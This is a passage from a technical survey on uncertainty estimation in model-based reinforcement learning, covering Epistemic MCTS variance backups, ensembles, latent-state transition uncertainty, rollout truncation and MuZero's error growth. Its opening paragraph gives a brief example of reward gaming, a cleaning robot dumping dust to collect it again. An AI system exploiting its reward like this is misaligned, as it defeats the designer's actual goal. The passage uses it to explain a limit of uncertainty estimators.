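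None of these methods can detect a badly chosen reward. Suppose a designer wants a clean room and rewards a robot for each gram of dust it collects. The robot can empty its container on the floor and collect the same dust again. With enough data, every member of an ensemble will correctly predict a high reward for doing so. The uncertainty is low because the agent has learned the signal it received, and more data of the same kind will only reduce it further.

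### Comparison of the estimators

| Estimator | What the builder trains | Signal | Extra cost | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Several complete networks | Variance of rewards and values | Training, memory and search multiplied by the number of members | All three, with transitions judged by their effect on rewards and values | Shared errors; noisy with few members |
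| Heads on a shared trunk | Several output heads on one latent state | Variance across heads | Small | Reward; value if each head has its own targets | Cannot reveal what the trunk has lost |
| Visit counts and hashed counts | Nothing | Falls with the number of visits | A table, plus a way to identify states | Reward and transition | Needs real states or a good hash code |
| Random network distillation | One predictor of a fixed random network | Squared prediction error | Two network calls per node | Reward and transition | Arbitrary scale; covers only the next step |
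| Latent transition disagreement | Several predictors of the next latent state | Variance of predicted states, or of the values they lead to | One call per predictor, plus value-head calls if translated | Transition | Latent distance may not matter for value |
| Value-uncertainty head | One head with a recursive target | Variance of the value beyond the leaf | One head, plus a local estimator | Value at leaves | Depends on the local estimator |
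| Implicit value ensemble | Nothing beyond the agent's own model and value function | Standard deviation of values after 0 to n steps | No parameters; some extra unrolling outside tree search | Value and model together | Both can agree and be wrong |

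## Backing uncertainty up the search tree

The estimators in the previous section give a variance for each predicted reward and leaf value, but the agent compares actions at the root by an average over many simulations. Epistemic MCTS (EMCTS; Oren et al., ICLR 2025) computes a standard deviation for that average. It first combines the variances along each simulation's path, then combines the results across all simulations that passed through the same edge. The derivation below treats the model's transitions as exact, because uncertain latent states add further terms.

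### Variance along one path

EMCTS keeps the ordinary backup, $G^{k-1} = r^k + \gamma G^k$, but treats every reward and the leaf value $v^l$ as a random variable whose variance is its epistemic uncertainty. In his master's thesis, *Deep Exploration by Planning With Uncertainty in Deep Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Oren (2022) took the outputs of MuZero's heads as the means of these variables. The search can then use the network's predictions unchanged and track a variance for each one.

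The variance of a sum of two random variables includes their covariance, so one step of the backup gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(G^{k-1})=\mathrm{Var}(r^k)+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G^k)+2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(r^k,G^k).$$

If the error in a reward is independent of the errors in everything after it, the last term is zero. Repeating the step from the leaf to the root then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(G^0)=\sum_{k=1}^{l}\gamma^{2(k-1)}\,\mathrm{Var}(r^k)+\gamma^{2l}\,\mathrm{Var}(v^l).$$

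This is the path formula in *E-MCTS* (Oren, Spaan and Böhmer, 2022), an earlier version of the ICLR paper. Anything the agent does not have to learn has zero variance, so only the leaf term remains for a planner like AlphaZero, which knows the rules of its game.

In this example, a path has three edges and the discount is 0.9. The rewards have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 from the root down, and the leaf value has a standard deviation of 1.0. The backup starts at the leaf and moves up to the root.

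| Point on the path | Variance of the return from there | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Third edge | 0.04 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 0.85 | 0.922 |
| Second edge | 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.85 = 0.7285 | 0.854 |
| First edge | 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.7285 = 0.600 | 0.775 |

The leaf accounts for 0.531 of the final 0.600, or 89%. Oren and colleagues expect the leaf to contribute most of the uncertainty in well-visited regions, because count-based local uncertainty falls quickly once the agent has tried an action. In those regions, the root's uncertainty estimate is therefore only about as good as the estimate of value uncertainty at the leaves.

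The formula requires unbiased heads, meaning that the average over all the answers consistent with the data equals the true reward or value. If the value head is 3 too high for every leaf of a certain kind, the return in the example is 2.19 too high, and the variance does not reflect this error. The formula also requires local variances in the right units, because any error in the scale of a novelty score carries over to the variance at the root.

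Independence along the path is harder to defend. Imagine a driving agent whose reward head has never seen ice. If it overestimates the reward for one icy stretch of road, it will probably overestimate the next one too, because the same weights produce both predictions. In the extreme case of full correlation, the standard deviations add up instead of the variances:

$$0.1+0.9\times0.2+0.81\times0.2+0.729\times1.0=1.171.$$

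No correlation can produce a larger figure than this. 0.775 is neither an upper nor a lower bound, since errors that tend to cancel would make the true standard deviation smaller than that.

The gap grows with depth. For a path with the same leaf and ten edges, each with a reward standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the return is 0.554 under independence and 1.651 under full correlation. The ratio has risen from 1.5 to 3.0. A planner that assumes independence may therefore be roughly right about short paths but much too confident about long ones.

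### Averaging over a node's visits

An edge that n simulations have passed through stores the mean of their n returns, Q. The variance of a mean depends on how the returns' errors vary together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(G_i,G_j).$$

If the errors were independent, every term with i ≠ j would be zero. For 100 simulations that each have a standard deviation of 0.775, the standard deviation of the mean would then be 0.775/√100, or 0.077. Oren and colleagues reject this assumption because MuZero uses one set of deterministic networks throughout the search. They rely instead on the fact that a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Substituting that limit for every term gives

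$$\mathrm{Var}(Q)\le\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(G_i)}\right)^2.$$

The standard deviation of the mean is therefore at most the mean of the standard deviations. For the 100 simulations, this bound is 0.775, the same as for a single simulation.

The two answers differ by a factor of ten, and the larger one is safer because the 100 returns are likely to share errors. They all include the reward on the edge itself, which the network predicted once and the tree stored. If that prediction is 0.1 too high, it raises every return, and therefore their mean, by 0.1. The leaves differ, but they are only a few imagined steps apart and the same value head evaluates them all. If the head had no training data from that region, its errors at neighbouring leaves are likely to have the same sign.

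The true figure usually lies between the two. If every pair of returns has a correlation of ρ and each return has a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the mean is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right).$$

With ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation in the example is 0.55. Even with ρ = 0.1 it is 0.256, more than three times the answer under independence, and 10,000 simulations would reduce it only to 0.245. Even modest shared error therefore makes the independent formula useless for a large search. The bound can also be too high, by a factor of three when ρ = 0.1, and ρ can't be determined from the tree alone.

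The thesis and *E-MCTS* instead averaged the variances and then took the square root. For two returns with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.2, this gives 0.72, whereas the later rule, which averages the standard deviations, gives 0.60. Both are upper bounds, but 0.60 is tighter.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport* (Dam, Stenger and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule in a different way. It represents each node's value as a normal distribution and computes a parent's distribution as the Wasserstein barycenter of its children's, which is the distribution with the smallest total weighted distance to them. With the commonly used squared distance, the parent's mean and standard deviation are the weighted averages of the children's means and standard deviations. However, the method is designed for highly random and partly hidden environments, not specifically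 for errors that come from limited training data.

In both cases, disagreement between branches does not increase the uncertainty. Suppose two simulations through an edge return 2 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean is 4 and its uncertainty is 0.1. This is reasonable because the returns differ due to later actions, which the agent will be free to choose.

EMCTS is less consistent about correlation. It allows for any correlation between simulations but assumes independence within each one, although the same network produces both sets of errors. Its 0.775 is thus safe against correlation between paths and unsafe against correlation along them. A builder who wants protection from both can replace the path rule with

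$$\mathrm{sd}(G^{k-1})=\mathrm{sd}(r^k)+\gamma\,\mathrm{sd}(G^k),$$

which costs no more to compute and gives 1.171 in the example.

### The procedure in words

Each edge in EMCTS stores the usual visit count N and mean value Q, along with the variance of its predicted reward and a running mean of standard deviations, D.

1. Start at the root and descend the tree. At each node, apply the usual selection rule with Q + βD in place of Q.
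2. On reaching an edge that no simulation has followed, expand the tree as MuZero does.
3. Ask the uncertainty estimators for the variance of the new reward and the variance of the leaf value. Store the reward variance on the edge.
4. Begin the backup with G equal to the leaf value and U equal to its variance.
5. At each edge on the way back to the root, replace G with r + γG and U with Var(r) + γ²U. Add one to N. Then add (G − Q)/N to Q and (√U − D)/N to D.
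6. Repeat until the simulations run out, then choose the real action from the visit counts at the root.

With β = 0, the search visits the same branches as ordinary MCTS but still returns a D for every action. The backup adds only a few arithmetic operations per edge, so almost all the extra computation comes from the estimators in step 3.

Several details are easy to get wrong in an implementation. MuZero rescales Q for the selection rule, so an implementation must divide D by the same range. If the values in the tree span 4 points, a D of 0.775 becomes 0.194. In *E-MCTS*, the displayed formula for an edge's variance omits the factor γ² on the later return, but the pseudocode includes it. Omitting it would raise the first edge's D in the example from 0.775 to 0.859. Oren's thesis uses the same symbol for a variance in the backup and a standard deviation in the selection rule. Only a standard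 deviation has the same units as Q, so an implementation must take the square root of the variance before computing the bonus.

Tree search gives more information than the value-uncertainty head alone because it evaluates the states each action leads to. In heat maps from one training run with an exact simulator, Oren and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimate at the root identified states leading to unvisited regions more consistently than the head's single prediction did.

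### The upper confidence bound and its conditions

An agent that explores by optimism needs a score that is unlikely to fall below the true value of an action, since an action with too low a score may never get a trial. Oren and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. Let $\hat M$ be the learned model, regarded as one draw from the models that the data leave open. Let $Q^\pi_{\hat M}$ be the value that policy π has in that model, and $Q^*$ the value of the best policy in the real environment. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

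$$Q^*\le\max_\pi\left[Q^\pi_{\hat M}+\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Q^\pi_{\hat M})}\right].$$

The proof begins with the optimal policy, π\*. It assumes that the average of the possible models is the true environment. With known transitions, a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average over the possible models equals its true value. The value of π\* in the learned model is therefore a random variable with mean Q\*. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/c². Setting c = 1/√δ means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Q\* is at most the value of π\* in the learned model plus c standard deviations. The agent doesn't know π\*, but the maximum of this sum over all policies is at least as large as the sum for π\*, so it also bounds Q\*.

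Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so it requires a large multiplier. For 95% confidence, the multiplier is 1/√0.05, or about 4.5, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution. In the worked example, the bonus would be 4.47 × 0.775 = 3.46. If errors along the path were fully correlated, the bonus would have to be 5.24, so wrongly assuming independence invalidates the stated guarantee.

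The multiplier in the theorem corresponds to β in the search, so a chosen β guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/β². For writing Subleq programs, Oren and colleagues set β = 1 and tried no other value. Chebyshev's inequality then guarantees a probability of at least zero, which a sharper version for errors in one direction raises to one half. Their Deep Sea agent with an exact simulator used β = 10, which would correspond to 99%, but they also tuned the scale of its novelty scores by hand. They did not derive either setting from the theorem, and they chose the Deep Sea value so that the agent would prioritize exploration until it had searched the whole environment.

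The tree search can also report a score below the maximum in the theorem. It picks the highest-scoring action separately at each node, but when variances add along a path, these choices may not maximise the score of the whole path. Suppose the first edge has an expected reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The next node offers action A, worth exactly 1, and action B, worth 0 with a standard deviation of 1.1. With β = 1 and no discounting, the search picks B at that node because B scores 1.1 and A scores 1. Over the whole path from the root, however, A scores 1 + 2 = 3 and B scores only √(4 + 1.21) = 2.28, so the search reports a score below the theorem's maximum. Adding standard deviations along the path, as in the correlation-safe rule, avoids this problem. The score is then an ordinary return in which every reward has a bonus of β times its standard deviation, so choosing the best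 action at each node also maximises the overall score.

Learned transitions cause a more serious problem, because the average value across the plausible models no longer equals the value in the average model. Consider an action that gives a reward of 1, after which the agent can repeat it with probability p and the episode otherwise ends. If the agent repeats it whenever possible, its value is 1/(1 − γp). With γ = 0.9 and data that leave p = 0 and p = 1 equally plausible, the possible values are 1 and 10, with an average of 5.5. In a model with the average probability, p = 0.5, the value is only 1.82. The proof holds only if these two figures are equal. They are equal when only the reward is unknown. If the action always repeats and its reward is either 0 at every step or 2 at every step, the possible values are 0 and 20, and their average of 10 is also the value when each step gives a reward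 of 1.

Oren and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem does not apply when the agent learns its transitions. The guarantee therefore covers an agent like AlphaZero, which has an exact simulator, but not MuZero. For a MuZero-style planner, Q + βD is a heuristic score with no stated probability of exceeding the true value. Experiments can show that it leads to good exploration, but the theorem does not justify reading a β of 4.5 as 95% confidence.

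### Why the root's figure changes with β

D is an average over visits, and β influences where those visits go, so the same network with the same data can produce different uncertainty figures for the same action. Suppose a root action leads to a node with two continuations. X has a value of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Y has a value of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The table shows plausible visit counts for three settings of β, ignoring discounting and the reward on the first edge.

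| β | Visits to X | Visits to Y | Mean value | Mean standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.116 |
| 0 | 85 | 15 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The uncertainty of the root action is seven times as high in the curious search as in the cautious one, although the agent has learned nothing in between. Each figure is reasonable for its own search because it describes the mixture of continuations which that search followed. A cautious agent that will choose X afterwards has little reason to worry about Y. But because the figure depends on the search as well as the action, a threshold such as "ask for help above 0.5" means something different under each β. Checking the accuracy of D in searches with β = 0 therefore doesn't justify relying on it in searches with β = 1.

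The mean value has the same weakness. KataGo's *Releases*, the release notes of an open-source Go program, describe how running many search threads at once forced some threads to search poor moves because others had already taken the good ones. The values of the poor moves distorted the averages enough to make the program miss tactics or play strange moves.

An untried continuation has no influence on D. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) does count untried actions when estimating a different quantity, the share of the tree below a node that remains unexplored. The method assigns 1 to a new leaf and 0 to a leaf where the game ends, then averages these values up the tree with more weight on the actions that the search prefers. It treats an untried action as if it had been tried once and had maximum uncertainty. EMCTS could adopt the same convention, which would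 prevent D from looking low merely because a search with few simulations had missed the uncertain branches. However, D would then depend on the number of available actions.

In a learning agent, β can affect future searches as well as the current one. Oren and colleagues' agent with a MuZero-type model trained its value-uncertainty head on targets that included the root uncertainty of later searches. That head supplies the leaf variances for future searches, so β affects those variances through what the head learns. For their agents with an exact simulator or a model that reconstructs the state, they used a target that doesn't depend on the search's visits. This target is the maximum, over the available actions, of local uncertainty plus discounted later uncertainty.

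### Weighting evaluations by their predicted error

A planner can also use uncertainty to decide how much each evaluation should count in the average. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (2023), a method called UA-Backpropagation multiplies each child's value by a weight before it updates the parent. The weight is a softmax of the negative uncertainty, so it is proportional to

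$$\exp(-\hat U/\tau),$$

where Û is the predicted uncertainty of the child and τ controls how strongly uncertainty matters. Suppose one child has a value of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and another has a value of 3 and an uncertainty of 1.0. With τ = 1, their weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the weighted average is 1.62 instead of 2. With τ = 0.2, the less certain child almost disappears and the average falls to 1.04.

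KataGo reportedly also weights its leaf evaluations by their predicted error. Its release notes list a "weight" among the analysis engine's outputs, along with two estimates by the network of its own uncertainty about a position, but they do not state that KataGo derives the weight from those estimates.

Such weights have a good statistical justification when several noisy measurements estimate the same quantity. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the most accurate weighted average weights each measurement in proportion to one over its variance. For standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0, the weights are 0.96 and 0.04. The leaves below a node fit this description only loosely. They represent different futures, and their errors may be correlated because the same network evaluates them all.

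Weighting also produces no uncertainty estimate at the root. The planner gets a single adjusted value that doesn't show how uncertain the evaluations behind it were, so it can't use that uncertainty as an exploration bonus or as a reason to stop and ask for help. The adjustment isn't reliably cautious either. If the uncertain child in the example had a value of −3 instead of 3, the plain average would be −1 and the weighted average with τ = 1 would be −0.24. The action would look safer because the estimate of the bad outcome was uncertain. Under EMCTS with a negative β, the same uncertainty would lower the action's score.

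## Carrying transition uncertainty forward through latent states

The backup in the previous section treats the latent state at every node as correct. If the learned dynamics function g gets that state wrong, the error affects every later reward and the leaf value, whereas an error in a predicted reward changes only one term of the return.

Suppose the data leave two equally plausible outcomes for an action. In one, the next three rewards are 1 each. In the other, they are all 0. The agent knows both situations well, so the reward head has no variance in either. The backup adds three zeros and reports no uncertainty, yet the undiscounted return is either 3 or 0, which is a standard deviation of 1.5. The law of total variance identifies the missing part:

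$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid s)]+\mathrm{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[G\mid s]).$$

The backup estimates only the first term, and only at the one state the model predicts. The second term measures how much the expected return depends on which state is the true one. Enlarging each reward's variance separately doesn't recover the second term. Each reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the two outcomes, and adding the three variances gives a standard deviation of 0.87. This is too small because the three rewards are either all high or all low.

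Value is also nonlinear in the dynamics, so transition uncertainty can distort the mean of the value estimate as well as its spread. For example, a robot may be equally likely to pass a pillar safely on the left or on the right, but a model that predicts the average position puts the robot inside the pillar.

In his thesis, Oren derived an approximation that carries a covariance matrix Σ for the latent state down the path:

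$$\Sigma_k\approx\Sigma_k^{\text{local}}+J\,\Sigma_{k-1}J^{\top}.$$

J is the Jacobian of g, the matrix of derivatives describing how a small change in one latent state alters the next. The derivatives of the reward and value heads convert Σ into extra variance for the reward and the leaf value. With a one-dimensional latent state and a local standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the standard deviation after ten steps is 0.17 if J = 0.8 and 0.92 if J = 1.2. Early errors can therefore fade or grow depending on the dynamics, an effect that a sum of local variances leaves out.

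Oren never tested this rule and set the state uncertainty to zero in his experiments. The rule needs a large covariance matrix at each node. For a latent state of 2,304 numbers (64 features in each cell of a 6-by-6 grid), the matrix has 5.3 million entries. The rule also relies on a linear approximation. If the value head is flat at the predicted state but drops sharply nearby, the derivative is zero and the rule adds nothing to the leaf's variance.

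### Ignoring state uncertainty

The option that takes the least computation is to leave state uncertainty out and rely on novelty in the reward estimate. A visit count or a random network distillation (RND) error covers both the reward and the transition at a given step, so an unfamiliar transition raises the variance on its own edge but not on later ones. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount is 0.9, and the first transition is unfamiliar and has the maximum reward variance of 1. If the model then predicts latent states that look familiar, the later variances may be close to zero and the path's standard deviation close to 1, even though the true return could be anywhere between −10 and 10.

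Oren and colleagues used this option with their MuZero-type model, and the agent still explored the Deep Sea benchmark successfully. However, its visit counts came from the true simulator, so a transition error could not make a new place look familiar. Only the uncertainty of the leaf value depended on the latent state. The experiment shows that forward propagation can be unnecessary when the model's errors don't affect the novelty signal. But after one wrong transition, an agent that computes novelty from its own latent states measures the novelty of the wrong place.

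The omission probably matters less for exploration than for caution. One high variance on a path may be enough to prompt a visit, which then supplies the missing data. For a cautious planner, the total variance along the path must be large enough to outweigh an overestimated return.

### Assuming the worst after the first unfamiliar transition

In an appendix, Oren and colleagues propose a rule that errs in the other direction. While every transition on a path appears in the data, the search uses its ordinary variances. From the first transition that does not, it gives every reward a variance of r_max² and the leaf value a variance of

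$$\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right)^2,$$

where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the leaf's standard deviation is 10. No larger figure is possible, since the return cannot leave the range from −10 to 10.

In the three-edge path from the previous section, the root's standard deviation was 0.775. If the second transition is unfamiliar, the rule raises the variances of the second and third rewards to 1 and the variance of the leaf to 100. The same backup then gives variances of 82 at the third edge, 67.42 at the second and 54.6 at the first, so the root's standard deviation rises to 7.39.

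This works as an exploration bonus. With β = 1, the path gains 7.39 points and outranks almost any familiar path until a real visit makes the transition familiar. Subtracting the same figure nearly rules the path out. If a familiar alternative is worth 2, the unfamiliar path needs an estimated return above 9.39 to beat it, and the maximum is 10. The uncertainty also raises the averages above the unfamiliar edge. If one in 50 visits goes to such a branch, the root action's mean standard deviation rises by about 0.15, even if the agent would never take that branch.

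The rule assumes that the environment is deterministic, so that one observation of a transition is enough to establish its outcome. It also assumes that the planner can tell which transitions are in the data. In a continuous environment, almost no transition repeats exactly, so the builder has to set a threshold on a novelty score. When a path's score crosses the threshold, its standard deviation can jump from below 1 to above 7. Below the threshold, the rule does not account for small state errors, even if they accumulate over many steps.

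Oren and colleagues concluded from their Deep Sea results that exploration did not need the maximal rule if the novelty signal was reliable. Their experiments used the milder floor of η/(1 − γ²) for leaves, which gives a standard deviation of 2.29 when the local variance η is 1. This formula treats later errors as independent, whereas the maximal rule allows them all to be in the same direction. Oren and colleagues regard their agent with a reconstruction model as an implicit version of the maximal rule, because its RND error was designed to stay high once predicted states stopped resembling real ones.

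### Following each ensemble member along the whole path

A planner can have each member of an ensemble predict its own sequence of latent states for the same actions, then compare the returns. A transition error then affects that member's later rewards and value through its own model, so the planner doesn't need to describe the uncertainty of a latent state, use a linear approximation, or assume independence.

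Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tested two versions of their planner, PETS, on simulated control tasks. Both versions made 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and predicted their paths with an ensemble of five networks. Each particle kept the same network for its whole path in one version and drew a new network at every step in the other.

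The spread depends heavily on whether the planner keeps one ensemble member for the whole rollout or redraws it at each step. Suppose half the members overestimate each reward by 0.1 and the other half underestimate it by 0.1. If the planner keeps one member, its total error after ten undiscounted steps is +1.0 or −1.0, so the spread is 1.0. If the planner redraws the member at each step, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the spread is 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32. After 100 steps, the spreads are 10 and 1.

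Persistent members fit the meaning of epistemic uncertainty better, because each member is a guess about how the environment works, and the environment's rules do not change at every step. Chua and colleagues add that persistence lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance among particles that follow the same member is aleatoric, and the variance between the members' averages is epistemic.

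In the PETS experiments, the propagation method had only a minor effect on performance, while the type of model mattered more. But PETS ranked action sequences by their mean reward over the particles and never used the spread as a bonus or penalty, so the result is weak evidence about which method gives a better uncertainty estimate.

Redrawing members at each step has become the usual practice in model-based reinforcement learning. A prominent criticism of it, *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025), found that the resulting rollouts spread out too much. The comparison was with the environment's own randomness, because the goal was imagined data that resembled real data. Redrawing can exaggerate that randomness and still understate the planner's uncertainty about the environment. Suppose the environment adds noise with a standard deviation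 of 0.1 at each step, and redrawing adds member error of the same size. After ten steps, the real spread is 0.32 and the rollout's is 0.45. The spread from member error alone is only 0.32, whereas it would be 1.0 if each rollout kept the same member throughout.

In a tree, each node stores one latent state per member, and each edge stores one mean return per member. After n simulations through an edge, member m's value for the action is

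$$Q_m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i^{(m)},$$

and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of Q₁ to Q_M. This removes the need for the worst-case bound on correlations between simulations. Suppose one member predicts returns of 3 and 5 for two simulations, and another predicts 5 and 3. Each simulation has a spread of 1, so averaging the standard deviations gives 1. Both members nevertheless value the action at 4, and the spread of their means is zero. If the first member is higher in both simulations, the disagreement remains. The estimate still misses errors that all members share, and it is noisy when there are few of them.

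A version that needs less computation draws one member at the root for each simulation and keeps it until the leaf. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024) call this root sampling in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, although their planner draws from a weighted mixture of members at each step. With root sampling, the search has to record returns separately for each member, because averaging them into a single value hides the members' disagreement. Simulations using different members may also have followed different branches, in which case some of the difference between the members' mean returns comes from the actions and not from the models.

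### Why latent states from separate models cannot be compared

This is simpler when the members predict physical quantities such as joint angles, as in PETS. Separately trained value-equivalent models don't share a coordinate system for their latent states. One may represent a position as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), while each model's value head returns 3 for its own vector. The vectors are 1.41 apart even though the models agree on the value the planner uses. Two models could also produce identical vectors and assign them different values.

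Nothing in MuZero's loss makes several dynamics models converge on the same representation, which Oren gives as a reason for leaving state uncertainty out of his experiments. The planner can't average the models' latent states or use the variance between them. It also can't pass one model's latent state to another model's dynamics function, which rules out resampling the model partway through a path. It can only keep each model on its own path and compare the predicted rewards and values.

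Oren suggests an explicit loss on the latent state as a possible remedy. Combined with one shared encoder, this loss would let the planner redraw members or measure disagreement between states, but the shared encoder would introduce blind spots.

*EpicWorldModel* (2026) feeds several random noise vectors into a single stochastic model and uses the variance of the resulting latent states as its uncertainty signal. The states are comparable because the same network produces them all in the same coordinates, but this means every sample also uses the same weights. In a random environment, a well-trained model should produce varied samples no matter how much data it has seen, so their variance mixes aleatoric uncertainty with whatever epistemic uncertainty it captures.

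Even where states are comparable, differences in value may be a better measure of uncertainty than differences in state. Chen and colleagues work with real state variables, but their penalty depends on how much the ensemble members' predictions of reward and value differ, not their predictions of the next state.

### Stopping the rollout

A planner can also stop using predictions that are likely to be unreliable. *World Models* (2026) describes MOReL, which learns from a fixed data set and ends an imagined rollout when the agent leaves the region the data cover.

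*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) explains the benefit with a bound on how far a policy's return in the model can exceed its real return. In the bound, a mismatch between model and environment at one step counts again at every later step. If the mismatch is the same at every step and γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 11.4 times the one-step mismatch over five steps and 100 times over an endless rollout. A planner can reduce the total by stopping early or staying where the model is accurate.

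Uncertainty can build up over a long path even when every step stays within a per-step limit. Ten steps with an uncertainty of 0.09 each all pass a limit of 0.1, but their total is 0.9. Infoprop (Frauenknecht et al., 2025) therefore also limits the accumulated uncertainty. In a simulation of a one-legged robot, its rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed closer to the real distribution than the 10- or 11-step rollouts of two earlier methods.

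Infoprop's measure does not work for the original MuZero, whose dynamics model is deterministic. The measure estimates how much uncertainty remains about the environment's random outcome after the model has drawn a sample. A deterministic model has no random outcome to infer, so the estimate is zero no matter how much the ensemble members disagree. An implementation would have to accumulate the members' disagreement about rewards and values instead.

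*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* stopped rollouts when the disagreement among five heads exceeded a threshold. It applied this rule to data from the four-legged robot ANYmal-D to save computation while training a model, and computed the loss only on the steps generated before the stop. The threshold was the model's typical disagreement two steps ahead at the end of a warm-up phase.

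| Training rollouts | Rollout steps executed | Error at 32 steps | Error at 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 3,250 | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Always 8 steps | 1,090 | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Stopped by uncertainty | 924 | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The adaptive rule used 72% fewer rollout steps than the fixed 32-step schedule. A fixed length of eight steps used 66% fewer, so most of the reduction came simply from shortening the rollouts. The benefit of using uncertainty appeared in the longest forecasts. These experiments did not test tree search. The rule averaged uncertainty over a batch and never stopped a rollout before its fourth step. A tree search has to evaluate each path separately and may encounter an unfamiliar transition at the first step.

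A search that stops at an unfamiliar transition also needs a value for the state where it stopped. If it evaluates the state before the transition, all unfamiliar actions from that state receive the same value and can't be ranked. If it evaluates the state after the transition, the value depends on the same uncertain prediction that caused the search to stop. The leaf therefore still needs an uncertainty estimate, which an exploring agent uses to raise the branch's score and a cautious agent uses to lower it.

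Oren's thesis suggests that a tree search could stop extending a branch when the extension raises the variance of the branch's value, a rule that needs no separate threshold. Suppose the search expands a leaf with a variance of 1.0 and finds a reward variance of 0.04 and a new leaf variance of 1.4. With γ = 0.9, the new total is 0.04 + 0.81 × 1.4 = 1.17, so the deeper estimate is less reliable and the search should stop. If the new leaf variance were 1.0, the total would fall to 0.85 and the search would continue. Oren did not test the rule. If the variances leave out state uncertainty, discounting will often make deeper estimates look more reliable than they are.

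*ELVIS* (2026), a planner for control from camera images, replaces the hard stop at a threshold with a gradual one. At each imagined step, an ensemble of value functions sets a weight λ that determines how much the return depends on predictions further ahead. If the value head gives 2 at the next state and the longer rollout gives 6, a weight of 0.9 produces 5.6 and a weight of 0.2 produces 2.8, before discounting. However, the blended value does not include an estimate of its own uncertainty.

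### Network calls per simulation

Each simulation normally adds one leaf, which takes one call to the dynamics function and one to the prediction function. A value-uncertainty head is part of the prediction function, so it needs no extra call. In the table, M is the number of ensemble members, P is the number of particles, and l is the depth of the leaf.

| Option | Network calls per simulation | Example |
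|---|---|---|
| Ignore state uncertainty | 2, plus the novelty estimator | 2 with counts, 4 with RND |
| Assume the worst after an unfamiliar transition | 2, plus the novelty estimator | 2 with counts, 4 with RND |
| Carry a covariance forward | 2, plus about one derivative pass per latent dimension | 2, plus about 2,300 passes |
| Persistent members, all on every path | 2M | 10 with five members |
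| Redrawn members in a shared latent space | 2P | 40 with 20 particles |
| One member per simulation | 2 to l + 1 | 2 to 11 at depth 10 |
| Stop at a threshold | At most 2, plus the estimator; none at a node where the search has already stopped | 0 to 4 with RND |

When each simulation uses one member, the amount of computation varies because that member may not yet have computed the latent states along the path. Stochastic models need more computation, since each member needs several particles to average out the randomness. *HopCast* (2025) uses a version of trajectory sampling that follows P particles for each of M models, which would require 2PM calls in a tree.

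Parallel hardware can reduce some of the delay, but the extra computation still leaves less for search. With 100 calls, a search can run 50 ordinary simulations, or 10 with five persistent members, which is too few to try all 18 actions in some Atari games. A builder could instead search with one model, then replay only the most visited paths through the others. Replaying five paths of depth six through four more members adds 140 calls, while using all five members throughout a 50-simulation search would add 400. The replay gives an uncertainty estimate for the final choice, but it happens after the search and so can't guide it.

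## Whether uncertainty estimates follow the real error along latent rollouts

Most rules for propagating uncertainty start from the local uncertainty of single predictions, but a planner's choice depends on trajectory-level error, the accumulated gap between a whole latent rollout and what the same actions would really produce. Local uncertainty is therefore useful only if it is higher for rollouts that have drifted far from reality. Researchers have measured how the error grows in MuZero's model. Others have found that ensemble disagreement does not track the error in a different family of latent models.

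### How MuZero's error grows

In 2023, He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so each sequence of actions had one true outcome. For h actions from a real state, the error was the gap between the discounted rewards in the environment and those in the model:

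$$e_h=\left|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\left(r^k_{\text{real}}-r^k_{\text{model}}\right)\right|.$$

This measure leaves out the value head, so it tests only the rollout.

The first test used the agent's own policy, for which the model should be most accurate, and only horizons used in training, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The error was close to zero at short horizons and grew consistently with the horizon. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data. In a later test over 50 steps, the errors were much larger.

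He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic. A more deterministic policy also collects less data about the alternatives.

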